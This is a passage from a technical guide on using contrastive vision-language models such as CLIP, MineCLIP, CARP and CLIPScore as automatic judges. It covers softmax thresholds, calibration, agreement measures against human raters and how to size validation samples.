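If the verdict is a label, the user can simply take the description with the highest score, as in zero-shot classification:

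label(x) = the k for which cos(x, tₖ) is largest

Choosing the label with the highest score needs neither a temperature nor a threshold. It works well when exactly one label must apply, for example when sorting pictures by the animal they show. But a lead of 0.001 gives the same verdict as a lead of 0.1.

### A softmax with a threshold

A pass or fail verdict needs a stricter test than coming first. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* applies a softmax to the goal g and the alternatives, and passes the output if the goal's share exceeds a threshold β:

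p(g|x) = exp(cos(x, g)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(x, tₖ)/τ)

verdict = pass if p(g|x) > β, otherwise fail

The sum in the denominator runs over the goal and all the alternatives. Rearranging the inequality shows what the threshold means in terms of cosines. The output passes when

Σₐ exp( (cos(x, a) − cos(x, g))/τ ) < (1 − β)/β

where a runs over the alternatives only. With one alternative, a multiplier of 100 and β = 0.8, the goal has to lead by about 0.014. Every further alternative adds a positive term to the sum, so a longer list makes the test harder.

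The next table works this through for one picture. The cosines are invented.

| Description | Cosine | Three labels, multiplier 100 | Three labels, multiplier 10 | Four labels, multiplier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a fox riding a bicycle" | 0.31 | 95% | 44% | 70% |
| "a dog riding a bicycle" | 0.28 | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| "a fox standing beside a bicycle" | 0.25 | 0.2% | 24% | 0.2% |
| "a coyote riding a bicycle" | 0.30 | – | – | 26% |

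With three labels and a multiplier of 100, the exponentials are in the ratio 1 to 0.050 to 0.002, so the top label gets 1 divided by their sum, or 95%. A multiplier of 10 shrinks the gaps, so the ratio becomes 1 to 0.74 to 0.55 and the top label gets 44%. Adding the coyote at the original multiplier adds 0.37 to the sum and cuts the fox's share to 70%. With β = 0.8, the picture passes in the first case and fails in the other two. The picture and its cosine with the goal, 0.31, are the same in all three cases, so the percentages can't be the probability that the picture shows a fox on a bicycle.

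Near-synonyms have an even larger effect. If the fourth label had been a paraphrase of the goal with the same cosine of 0.31, the goal's share would have dropped to 49%. CARP's nine critiques include both "This kind of drags on" and "This is boring", which many readers would choose for the same story. A user who wants one verdict on dullness can add the two percentages, or treat the sentences as paraphrases and average them.

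### Verdicts on whole episodes

A judge that scores a video or game frame by frame has many chances to make a mistake. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, the rule applies to each new frame, and an episode ends as soon as one frame passes. This suits goals with a clear end state, but a single false pass makes the whole episode count as a success. If a judge wrongly passed one frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly pass 63% of failed episodes lasting 1,000 frames. Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but long episodes still need a strict threshold.

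MineCLIP's rule uses the whole episode. At each step t, the model compares the latest 16 frames with the goal and with other prompts, N prompts in all. The step's reward is

rₜ = max(Pₜ − 1/N, 0)

where Pₜ is the goal's share of the softmax. Subtracting 1/N removes the share that the goal would get if the model couldn't tell the prompts apart. The episode counts as a success if the average of rₜ over its steps exceeds a threshold.

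A few misjudged moments have little effect on an average. But the average also depends on how long the agent appears to be doing the task. An agent that digs a hole quickly and wanders off may get a lower average than one that digs slowly and never finishes.

Raising the threshold lowers the success rate for the same episodes, and the original MineCLIP paper doesn't give its thresholds. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured success rates for "dig a hole" at different thresholds. They trained one agent on MineCLIP's score and another on CLIP4MC's, ran each for 100 episodes of 200 steps, and graded the results with MineCLIP. The original paper reports a 91.6% success rate for this task. At thresholds where the MineCLIP-trained agent succeeded around 90% of the time, the CLIP4MC-trained agent did almost as well, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that it would probably have had a high success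 rate under the original threshold too.

The CLIP4MC agent's average reward was lower, however. When rewards are never negative, an agent's mean reward equals the area under the curve of its success rate against the threshold, so the CLIP4MC agent must have had a lower success rate at some thresholds. Two agents could therefore look equal at one threshold and differ at another. Publishing the whole curve avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues also plotted an agent that acts at random, which gives an easy check on the threshold. If many of the random agent's episodes pass, the threshold is too low.

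### VLM-RM's baseline projection

In many tasks, every image shows nearly the same scene. A picture of a standing robot already has much in common with "a humanoid robot kneeling", because both involve a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce the influence of such shared content in their method, VLM-RM, by adding a baseline description, "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be the unit-length embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline. Draw the line L through b and g, and let proj(s) be the point on L closest to s. The reward is

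R(s) = 1 − ½ | α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g |²

where α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine, because |s − g|² = 2 − 2 cos(s, g) for arrows of length 1.

The effect of α is easier to understand after splitting the distance into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

R(s) = 1 − ½ [ |proj(s) − g|² + (1 − α)² |s − proj(s)|² ]

The second term contains everything about the image that doesn't help to separate the goal from the baseline. Setting α to 0.5 cuts its weight to a quarter, and setting α to 1 removes it. The score then depends only on the image's position on the line, which is determined by cos(s, g) − cos(s, b). Full projection therefore ranks images exactly as a softmax over the goal and the baseline would, unless that difference is so large that an image lands beyond g.

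For example, suppose one image has a cosine of 0.31 with both the goal and the baseline, and another has 0.30 with the goal and 0.27 with the baseline. The ordinary cosine ranks the first image higher, but full projection ranks the second higher because that image matches "kneeling" better than it matches a robot in general.

Rocamonde and colleagues tested the projection by comparing rewards with a person's labels of which images showed the robot kneeling. Some projection brought the rewards closer to the labels, especially for smaller CLIP models. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, redrawn with realistic textures, the projected reward rose roughly with the slope, making it easier for an agent to learn from. The direction from baseline to goal may leave out something important, so the researchers treated α as a setting to tune and found most intermediate values better than 0 or 1.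 However, their main results with the humanoid robot used α = 0, so the projection is optional even for that task.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its percentages match how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. A common measure, which *Prompting without Panic* (2025) uses, is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more predictions more weight:

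ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

By this measure, CLIP does surprisingly well on standard image classification. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized version of CLIP on 11 image collections, with a multiplier of 100 and descriptions of the form "a photo of a [class name]". It averaged 64% accuracy and a calibration error of 4.3 percentage points. The error ranged from 2.0 on ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, to 8.2 on photographs of textures.

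Those numbers don't show that the 95% in the fox example is reliable. Each of these tests used a fixed list of classes that always included the correct one, but a list that a user makes up may well lack the true description of a bad output. Good calibration also doesn't imply good accuracy. On photographs of aircraft, CLIP was right only 24% of the time with a calibration error of 5.5, so its confidence was usually low as well. CLIP's own multiplier is a reasonable starting point, but a user needs labelled examples to find out what the resulting percentages mean for a new list of descriptions.

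Optimising the descriptions can make calibration much worse. Liang and colleagues studied test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the wording's internal representation separately for each image. The method makes many altered copies of the image, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and changes the representation to make their average prediction even more confident. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but calibration error rose from 4.3 to 11.3. The researchers brought the error back to 4.3 without losing accuracy by choosing a temperature that matched the tuned model's confidence to the untuned model's.

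With labelled examples, a user can fit the temperature directly. The standard method picks the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest probability, that is, the one that minimises

−Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ|xᵢ; τ)

where yᵢ is the correct label of example i. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) includes a proof that a higher temperature always lowers the top label's percentage and never changes the order of the labels. Fitting it can therefore correct overconfidence but can't fix a single wrong label.

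*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the scores and can be used for pass or fail verdicts. It usually gives the probability of a pass as 1/(1 + exp(−(As + B))), where s is the score and the user fits A and B to labelled examples. Unlike the softmax percentage, this probability estimates how often outputs with that score deserve to pass. The paper reports that calibration fitted on one set of examples carries over to new data of the same kind.

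Fitting a temperature helps some contrastive models more than others. *Language as a Label* (2025) compares several of them on recognising everyday postures. A single temperature brought the confidence of the CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy, but it helped SigLIP less, because SigLIP's training scored each image-text pair independently.

### Setting the threshold on labelled examples

The right threshold depends on which mistakes matter more. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a generative judge to decide whether a robot had completed a task, then trained the robot on the attempts it passed, so a false pass would have trained the robot to repeat a failure. They checked the judge against 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand. When it answered "yes" or "no", it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of its passes were wrong. They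 then accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false passes. They don't mention checking the 0.8 threshold on a separate set of attempts, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

The same approach works for a contrastive judge. The user collects outputs from the generator that the judge will grade and has people label them good or bad without seeing the judge's scores. The user then chooses the settings on one part of the collection and keeps the rest as a test set. Similar outputs, such as passages from one story or episodes with the same starting point, should go in the same part. Otherwise the test set will partly repeat examples used to tune the judge.

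The threshold is chosen after the descriptions, alternatives and multiplier, because changing any of them changes the scores. Changing the multiplier can even change how outputs rank. Suppose one output has cosines of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.21 with three labels, and another has 0.31, 0.28 and 0.28. At a multiplier of 100, the top label gets 88% for the first output and 91% for the second. At a multiplier of 10, it gets 46% and 40%. Because the order reverses, no change of threshold can make the two settings equivalent.

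The user then tries a range of thresholds on the tuning examples and counts the mistakes at each one. Suppose five good outputs have softmax shares of 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.74 and 0.58, and five bad ones have 0.88, 0.62, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12.

| Threshold | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed | Cost if both mistakes count as 1 | Cost if passing a bad output counts as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
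| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the thresholds 0.5 and 0.7 are tied. If passing a bad output is three times as bad as failing a good one, 0.9 is the best of the three. Ten examples are too few for a real decision. Even with 100 bad outputs, of which the judge passes 5, the true rate of false passes could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

After fixing the threshold, the user grades the test set once and reports that result. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the test results would turn the test set into more tuning data, as would trying twenty wordings and reporting the one that did best on the test set.

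A threshold that suits one description may not suit another. Specific descriptions can reach higher scores than vague ones, so a raw cosine threshold that works for "a fox riding a bicycle" may be too high for "an animal outdoors". A softmax share depends on the list of alternatives, so a threshold set with one list may not suit another. Setting a separate threshold for each description is safest, but it multiplies the labelling work. A new generator also needs new labels, because its outputs may score differently from the old one's even when they are equally good.

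## Checking the verdicts against human raters

Users can check how far to trust a judge by comparing its verdicts with human grades of the same outputs. The result is usually a single figure, such as an F1 of 97 or a correlation of 51. That figure means little unless the reader also knows which outputs were tested and what a judge that ignored them would have scored.

### Measures for each kind of verdict

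For a pass or fail verdict, precision is the share of passed outputs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of deserving outputs that passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If TP is the number of good outputs that passed, FP the number of bad outputs that passed and FN the number of good outputs that failed, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

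In the previous section's example of five good and five bad outputs, a threshold of 0.7 passed four good outputs and one bad one, so precision, recall and F1 were all 0.80. A threshold of 0.9 passed two good outputs and no bad ones, which raised precision to 1 but cut recall to 0.40 and F1 to 0.57.

F1 ignores the bad outputs that the judge correctly failed. A judge that passes everything has a recall of 1, and if half the outputs are good, its precision is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. On a balanced test set, a judge with an F1 of 0.60 therefore has a lower F1 than passing every output unchecked.

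Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which judge and people give the same label, can also flatter a judge when one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the people use each label. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gives an example in which a generative judge graded computer-using agents on two questions. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 93.75% of the time on both, but κ was 0.914 for the first question and 0.819 for the second. These values imply that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement on the first question and 65% on the second.

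When people score or rank outputs, a rank correlation measures how well the judge agrees with them. For Kendall's τ, C is the number of pairs of outputs that the judge and people put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, τ is (C − D) divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rate four captions 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the judge's scores are 0.33, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.20. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's ρ, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, is 0.80 for the same captions. Many papers report these figures multiplied by 100.

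| Verdict | Suitable measure | Result for a judge that ignores the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Precision and recall, with F1 as a summary | F1 of 0.67 if it passes everything and half the outputs are good |
| One label out of several | Share of correct labels, and κ | κ of 0 |
| Preference between two outputs | Share of pairs on which it agrees with people | 50% |
| Numerical score or ranking | Kendall's τ or Spearman's ρ | About 0 |

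People also disagree with one another, so a judge can't be expected to match every rater. In *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), experienced Minecraft players rated videos of the game. Different players' ratings of the same video correlated at 0.83 for progress on the task and 0.69 for creativity. A judge whose ratings correlated at 0.65 with a player's would be close to human level on creativity but well short of it on progress.

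A majority vote is more stable than any one person's opinion, so it is easier for a judge to agree with the majority than for one person to agree with another. A fair test compares each rater with the majority of the other raters, then does the same for the judge.

### CARP and its 200 readers

Matiana and colleagues recruited 200 college-educated native English speakers through the website Prolific. Each person read three of the seven short stories and picked critiques from the list of nine. The researchers encouraged them to pick at least two, and they picked 3.2 on average. Each story had about 86 readers, which is enough to find out what people think of it.

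For each story, the researchers counted the votes for each critique and applied a softmax to turn the counts into a distribution, nine shares that add up to 100%. They did the same with CARP's nine scores and measured the cosine similarity between the two distributions. For the largest version of CARP, the similarity reached 0.9 in some cases. The smaller versions did worse on average.

The researchers compared CARP with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021. They measured the probability GPT-J assigned to each critique given the story, using two different prompts, and also tested a version they had trained on the same reviews as CARP. CARP matched the readers' judgments more closely than all three, and the GPT-J trained on reviews did worst. The test put GPT-J at a disadvantage because a sentence's probability depends partly on how common the sentence is in general, an effect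 that a contrastive score largely removes. Subtracting each critique's log-probability without the story from its log-probability with the story would have been fairer.

A similarity of 0.9 sounds high, but a judge that ignores the story can reach it too. Suppose that two critiques hold 20% each of the readers' distribution and the other seven share the remaining 60% equally. A flat judge, which gives every critique one ninth, has a similarity to a human distribution h of

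cos(flat, h) = 1 / (3|h|)

Here |h| is 0.363, so the flat judge scores 0.92. A judge that gives its two 20% shares to the wrong critiques still scores 0.80. The measure is strict only when the readers' answers are lopsided. If one critique received half the answers and the others split the rest equally, the flat judge would score 0.63.

Matiana and colleagues do not report how a flat judge, one that gives every critique equal weight, would score, or how flat the readers' answers were. The flatness of the answers depends on what went into the softmax. If it was raw vote counts, a lead of five votes would become odds of 148 to 1, so one critique would usually get nearly all the weight and a flat judge would score about 0.33. If it was the share of readers who chose each critique, even a unanimous choice would get only 2.7 times the weight of a critique that nobody chose, and a flat judge would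 score at least 0.88 on any story.

The paper describes the human scores as counts, which is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.9. CARP's cosines probably differ by only a few tenths, so their softmax is nearly flat unless they are first multiplied by a large number. Either the human distributions were also fairly flat, or the researchers rescaled one of the two sets of scores.

CARP's lead over GPT-J is more informative than the 0.9 because all the models were scored on the same stories with the same measure. But a model can score better on this measure just by spreading its weight more evenly. The researchers also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. It has a similar weakness. In the example with two critiques at 20%, the flat judge gets 0.08, better than the 0.19 for the judge that favours the wrong two.

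A rank correlation between votes and scores, calculated separately for each story, would avoid the problem, because a judge that gives every critique the same score can't do well on it. Another useful baseline is the average of the readers' answers to the other six stories. If CARP can't beat that, it may have learned only which complaints people usually make, and nothing about the story being judged. Seven stories are too few to settle the question. If CARP had picked the readers' favourite critique for five of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

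### MineCLIP's high and low results

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on pass or fail verdicts. For each of four tasks, they asked people to collect 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. They then split the 200 average rewards into two groups using K-means, a method that sorts numbers into groups around their centres, and set the threshold at the midpoint between the two centres.

They also tried five harder tasks, using 50 labelled YouTube clips for each task and a set of negative examples whose size and contents they don't describe. The table gives the F1 score for all nine tasks as a percentage.

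| Task | MineCLIP, transformer version | MineCLIP, averaging version | Unchanged CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
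| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |

On the first four tasks, MineCLIP made almost no mistakes. An F1 of 97.4 means about five errors in 200 episodes. The original CLIP did worse on portals and carpets than a judge that passes every episode would have. It nearly matched MineCLIP on oceans, probably because water in the game looks much like real water, as the researchers suggest.

The test was easier than ordinary use in two ways. People picked the episodes as examples of success or failure, so there may have been few borderline cases, such as a half-dug hole. K-means also set the threshold from the test episodes. It doesn't use the labels, but it works best when the two groups are of similar size, and the researchers had made them equal. If only one episode in twenty succeeded, both cluster centres could end up among the failures.

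Results varied much more on the harder tasks. Both versions of MineCLIP scored about 96 on riding a minecart, which has a distinctive look. On building a house, the averaging version did worse than unchanged CLIP. A house takes a long time to build and can look like many other buildings. If the negative set also had 50 clips, neither version beat a judge that passes every house clip. The clips came from YouTube, like MineCLIP's training data, so these results may not carry over to an agent's clumsier play.

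Zheng and colleagues got a far lower result. They collected 500 videos of agents and people attempting 60 tasks, and had 20 experienced players compare pairs of attempts at the same task. The players could choose the better video, call a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner and checked whether MineCLIP's scores favoured the same video. MineCLIP's F1 averaged 34.6, with 73 for mining, 45 for building, 44 for crafting, 11 for survival and 0 for exploration. A generative judge averaged 84 on the same pairs.

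A judge can have an F1 of 0 even when some of its verdicts are right. F1 treats one answer as positive, for example "video A is better", and is 0 whenever the judge never gives that answer correctly. Suppose A is better in 10 of 20 pairs. A judge that ignores the videos and always answers "B" is right half the time but has an F1 of 0. If it always answered "A" instead, it would still be right half the time, but its F1 would be 67.

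This could happen to MineCLIP through ties. Its reward is set to zero whenever the goal's share of the softmax is no higher than chance, so two poor attempts can both score zero. If the software then chose B by default, F1 for A would be much lower. Zheng and colleagues don't state which answer counted as positive, so the F1 score of 34.6 can't be converted into a share of correct verdicts. Plain accuracy would have been a better measure for these pairs.

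Even with that doubt, the gap between 97 and 34.6 is too large to come from the formula alone. The tasks also differed, as the set of 60 includes crafting and fighting, where success may depend on a small item or a brief event. The sampling differed too, because every success in the earlier test could be compared with clear failures, whereas two attempts at the same task may both succeed, or both fall short by different amounts.

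The type of verdict probably matters too. MineCLIP's average reward can favour slow attempts over quick ones. This matters little when telling an agent that digs from one that never does, but it could easily reverse the order of two successful attempts. Unclear cases are an unlikely explanation, because dropping ties and pairs in which both videos were bad should have made the comparison easier.

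Nobody has tested these explanations separately. One way would be to collect preferences between attempts at the original four tasks, and pass or fail labels for the 60 newer ones. Until then, the F1 of 97 to 100 supports using MineCLIP to recognise success at a few visually obvious tasks, but not to rank agents.

### CLIPScore's correlations

CLIPScore has no pass mark, so Hessel and colleagues mainly used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, to compare it with human ratings. Flickr8K-Expert contains 17,000 expert ratings of captions, from 1 for an unrelated caption to 4 for one without errors. Flickr8K-CF has 145,000 yes-or-no verdicts from online workers, and a caption's rating is its share of yes votes. Composite has 12,000 human ratings. CLIPScore's correlations, multiplied by 100, were 51.2 on Flickr8K-Expert, 34.4 on Flickr8K-CF and 53.8 on Composite. SPICE, an older measure that compares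 a caption with several human-written ones, reached 44.9, 24.4 and 40.3.

Newer CLIP-type models have raised these figures. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (Gomes, Zerva and Martins, 2025) calculated CLIPScore with 19 models, and *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) compared CLIPScore with newer judges. The table also includes VICR, a more recent collection of rated captions. PAC-S++ is a later version of PAC-S, the caption judge trained partly on generated captions and images.

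| Judge and year of measurement | Flickr8K-Expert (τ_c) | Flickr8K-CF (τ_b) | Composite (τ_c) | VICR (τ_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore with a ViT-B model, 2021 | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 | – |
| CLIPScore with a ViT-B model, 2025 | 51.5 | 34.4 | 51.4 | 67.1 |
| CLIPScore with a ViT-B model, 2026 | 52.3 | 35.3 | 51.8 | 70.8 |
| CLIPScore with Apple's ViT-H model, 2025 | 56.6 | 38.5 | 55.9 | 74.4 |
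| PAC-S++, larger version, 2026 | 57.4 | 38.5 | 59.4 | 75.2 |
| BEiTScore, larger version, 2026 | 60.2 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 78.8 |

In the 2025 comparison, replacing the ViT-B model with Apple's much larger one added 4 to 7 points. BEiTScore did even better, but it is not a contrastive judge. It processes the image and caption together, and its training data included human ratings, including some from VICR. Figures from different studies are hard to compare. CLIPScore with a ViT-B model scored 67.1 on VICR in one study and 70.8 in another, a difference larger than many claimed improvements.

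The labels τ_b and τ_c stand for two ways of dealing with ties, which are common because people use only a few grades. With n captions, n₀ pairs of captions, n₁ pairs tied in the human ratings, n₂ pairs tied in the judge's scores and m grades,

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

τ_c = 2m(C − D) / (n²(m − 1))

The choice of correlation coefficient can greatly change the result. For the original CLIP model on Flickr8K-CF, Gomes and colleagues report a τ_b of 34.4, a τ_c of 17.8 and a Spearman's ρ of 42.4, all from the same scores. The choice can also change which model ranks higher. On Flickr8K-Expert, a multilingual model from the organisation LAION scored higher than Apple's model on τ_b (57.4 to 56.3) but lower on τ_c (54.3 to 56.6).

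Tied human ratings also prevent a judge with no tied scores from reaching a τ_b of 100. Even if the judge orders every other pair correctly, its maximum is √((n₀ − n₁)/n₀). Dividing the formula for τ_c by the one for τ_b shows that this maximum is slightly less than τ_c/τ_b, which for Flickr8K-CF is 17.8/34.4, or 0.52. CLIPScore's 34.4 is therefore at least two-thirds of the highest value such a judge could reach.

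These correlations mostly reflect whether a caption fits its image overall. Gomes and colleagues warn that the collections consist largely of short captions and are of little use for measuring sensitivity to details. BEiTScore was trained in part to reject captions with planted errors. When the larger version was trained without that part, its correlations in the table fell by only 0 to 2.4 points.

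CLIPScore's agreement with human raters varies widely with the kind of captions it compares. In Pascal-50S, 48 people judged each pair of captions, and Hessel and colleagues counted how often CLIPScore gave the higher score to the majority's choice. It did so 99.3% of the time when people had written both captions and one was wrong for the image, 96.4% when a person had written one and a machine the other, and 70.4% when machines had written both. For two correct human captions, the figure was 56.5%, only a little better than chance. The average over all four groups was 80.7%.

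The Pascal-50S raters compared the captions with another human caption and never saw the image, which may have put CLIPScore at a disadvantage. Hessel and colleagues ran a test without this problem. They took 250 personal photographs that had never been online, had two systems caption them, and chose the more accurate caption themselves. CLIPScore agreed with the majority of three raters on 86% of the images, while human agreement was 93%.

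Choosing the shorter caption would have matched the raters' preference 72% of the time. Always choosing the caption from Microsoft's system would have matched it 81% of the time, about 5 points below CLIPScore. If the 93% figure for human agreement is the average between two raters, each rater agreed with the majority about 96% of the time, and CLIPScore was 10 points behind the raters instead of 7.

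CLIPScore did much worse when a good caption had to do more than describe the picture. For news photographs, it agreed with people on 65% of pairs, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older measure that used the published caption. The better caption often gave a fact that nobody could get from the picture, such as which organisation had arranged a house tour. When people chose the more engaging of two captions written in the style of a personality, CLIPScore agreed with them 57% of the time, the same as a rule based only on the captions' length.

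Ranking whole captioning systems needs its own test. Across 12 systems from a 2015 competition, average CLIPScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with how often people rated a system's captions as good as a human's or better. With only 12 systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.9. Hessel and colleagues have doubts about the test for this reason.

### When successes are rare

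A balanced test set can make a judge look far more useful than it will be in practice. If a judge correctly classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures, then on a test set with 100 of each it passes 90 successes and 10 failures, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90.

If the same judge grades 1,000 outputs of which only 5% succeed, it passes 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Only 45 of the 140 outputs it passes are real successes, so its precision is 32%. The judge is as accurate as before, but its precision is low because there are many more failures for it to pass by mistake.

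| Real successes in 1,000 outputs | Outputs passed | Precision | F1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 260 | 69% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 140 | 32% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 108 | 8% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Raw agreement with people is 90% in every row. When 5% of outputs succeed, a useless judge that fails every output would agree with people 95% of the time. The pass rate is also misleading, because the judge passes 14% of outputs when only 5% succeed. A reported rate can be corrected if the judge's error rates are known.

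If π is the share of successes, the general formula is

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-pass rate × (1 − π))

where the false-pass rate is the share of failures that the judge passes. When successes are rare, the false-pass rate matters most, and even MineCLIP's best results leave it uncertain. The averaging version made no mistakes on 100 failed attempts to dig a hole. When a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 3%. If it were 3%, the judge would pass about 28 failures along with the 50 successes in 1,000 outputs, and precision would be 64%.

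### Drawing and sizing a validation sample

The test set from the previous section can serve as the validation sample if it has the same mix of tasks or prompts as real use. It shouldn't be limited to clear successes and failures, because that would leave out the cases the judge is most likely to get wrong.

A purely random sample is wasteful if successes are rare. If 200 outputs were drawn from the 1,000 in the example, the judge would have passed only about 28 of them, and the margin of error on precision would be about 17 percentage points. Running the judge first and then sampling at random from its passes and failures separately is better. With 100 of each, the margin shrinks to 9 points.

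*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a human check of a judge for computer-using agents. For each of 16 applications, the researchers drew 30 attempts that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected. Three annotators, who did not know the judge's scores, labelled each attempt as a full success, a partial success or a failure. Of the 480 accepted attempts, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 406 were partial successes, 49 were failures and 25 were full successes that the judge had wrongly rejected. The partial-success category was useful because it showed that the judge was mostly rejecting unfinished work.

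The results then have to be weighted by how often the judge passes and fails outputs in real use. In the example with 1,000 outputs, about 32 of the 100 sampled passes and 99 of the 100 sampled failures would be correct. Unweighted agreement would be 66%, but weighting the passes at 14% and the failures at 86% raises it to 90%. In *CUA-Universe*, the weighted agreement was 97.0% and κ was 0.94.

Precision can be estimated directly from the sampled passes, but recall also depends on how many successes were wrongly rejected. In the example, there are only five among 860 rejected outputs. A sample of 100 would miss all five about half the time, making recall look perfect. Finding none in 100 only shows that the share is probably below 3%, so there could still be up to 26 missed successes and recall could be as low as 63%. Labeling more of the rejected outputs, especially those just under the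 threshold, would give a better estimate of recall, provided the outputs near the threshold are weighted separately.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a sensible labelling procedure. Two raters went through some shared examples together, then followed written instructions to label every case independently, without seeing the automatic grade. The raters' agreement with each other should be reported next to the judge's agreement with them. If two careful people often disagree about whether a story drags, the instructions may need work before anyone concludes that the judge is inaccurate.

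The number of labels depends on the precision needed. To estimate a rate p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, the user needs about

n = 3.84 p(1 − p) / d²

If precision is around 90%, human raters need to check 35 passes to estimate it with a margin of error of 10 points, or 139 for a margin of 5 points. If precision is around 50%, they need to check 96 or 385. To show that the false-pass rate is below 1%, the user needs about 300 real failures with no false passes.

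These numbers apply to each result reported separately. With 30 accepted attempts per application, the true error rate in any one application could still be 10% even if raters find no errors. The formula also assumes that outputs are independent. Ten passages from one story, or ten episodes from the same starting point, may share the same difficulty and provide little more information than one. With a fixed labelling budget, adding stories is usually better than adding passages or raters.

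## Deciding between a contrastive judge, a supervised classifier and a generative judge

A user who has a sample of human labels can also test whether another kind of judge would do better. A supervised classifier takes little compute to run once trained, while a generative judge needs no training examples but takes much more compute per output. Most published comparisons of the three use images, so there is less evidence for stories and video.

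### Zero-shot CLIP and supervised classifiers

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP, which was given only the class names, with a supervised classifier on 27 image datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time. CLIP was more accurate on 16 of the 27.

The results varied widely by subject. CLIP was ahead by more than 20 percentage points on car models and types of food, and by 14.5 points on a large collection of human actions. It was behind by more than 10 points on flower species and aircraft models. It was also weak at classifying satellite images, recognising traffic signs, detecting tumours in tissue samples and counting objects in a scene. Counting matters when judging generated images because many prompts specify how many objects to show.

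ResNet-50 was a fairly weak baseline. Anyone who has CLIP and enough labels can train the same kind of linear classifier on CLIP's own embeddings, and this usually beats the zero-shot method. On most of the collections, zero-shot CLIP was 10 to 25 points behind. On ImageNet, it scored 76.2% and the supervised classifier 85.4%, even after Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 points by rewording the descriptions. Zero-shot CLIP came within 3 points on only five collections, all of them easy enough for both methods to score above 90%.

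With very few labels, zero-shot CLIP does better than a supervised classifier. On average, it was as accurate as a linear classifier trained on four examples per class. Four pictures of foxes might all have snow in them, so a classifier trained on them could learn to recognise snow instead of foxes. The description "a photo of a fox" avoids this ambiguity because it names the animal.

Matching zero-shot CLIP took from less than one to 184 labels per class, with a median of 5.4 and 16 for ImageNet. So "zero-shot" may save fewer labels than it seems to. A user needs at least 100 or so labelled outputs anyway to set a threshold and test the judge, and the ones set aside for tuning may be enough to train a linear classifier on the same embeddings. Training the classifier takes little extra work, so it is worth comparing it with the zero-shot judge on the test set. The classifier works less well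 if one class is rare, because 100 outputs with a 5% success rate contain only about five successes.

These figures are from 2021, and encoders have improved since. In Mistral's 2026 comparison of open models, the best one labelled 81.6% of images correctly on average. That comparison included no supervised classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed. A better encoder should help both methods, because a supervised classifier can use its embeddings too.

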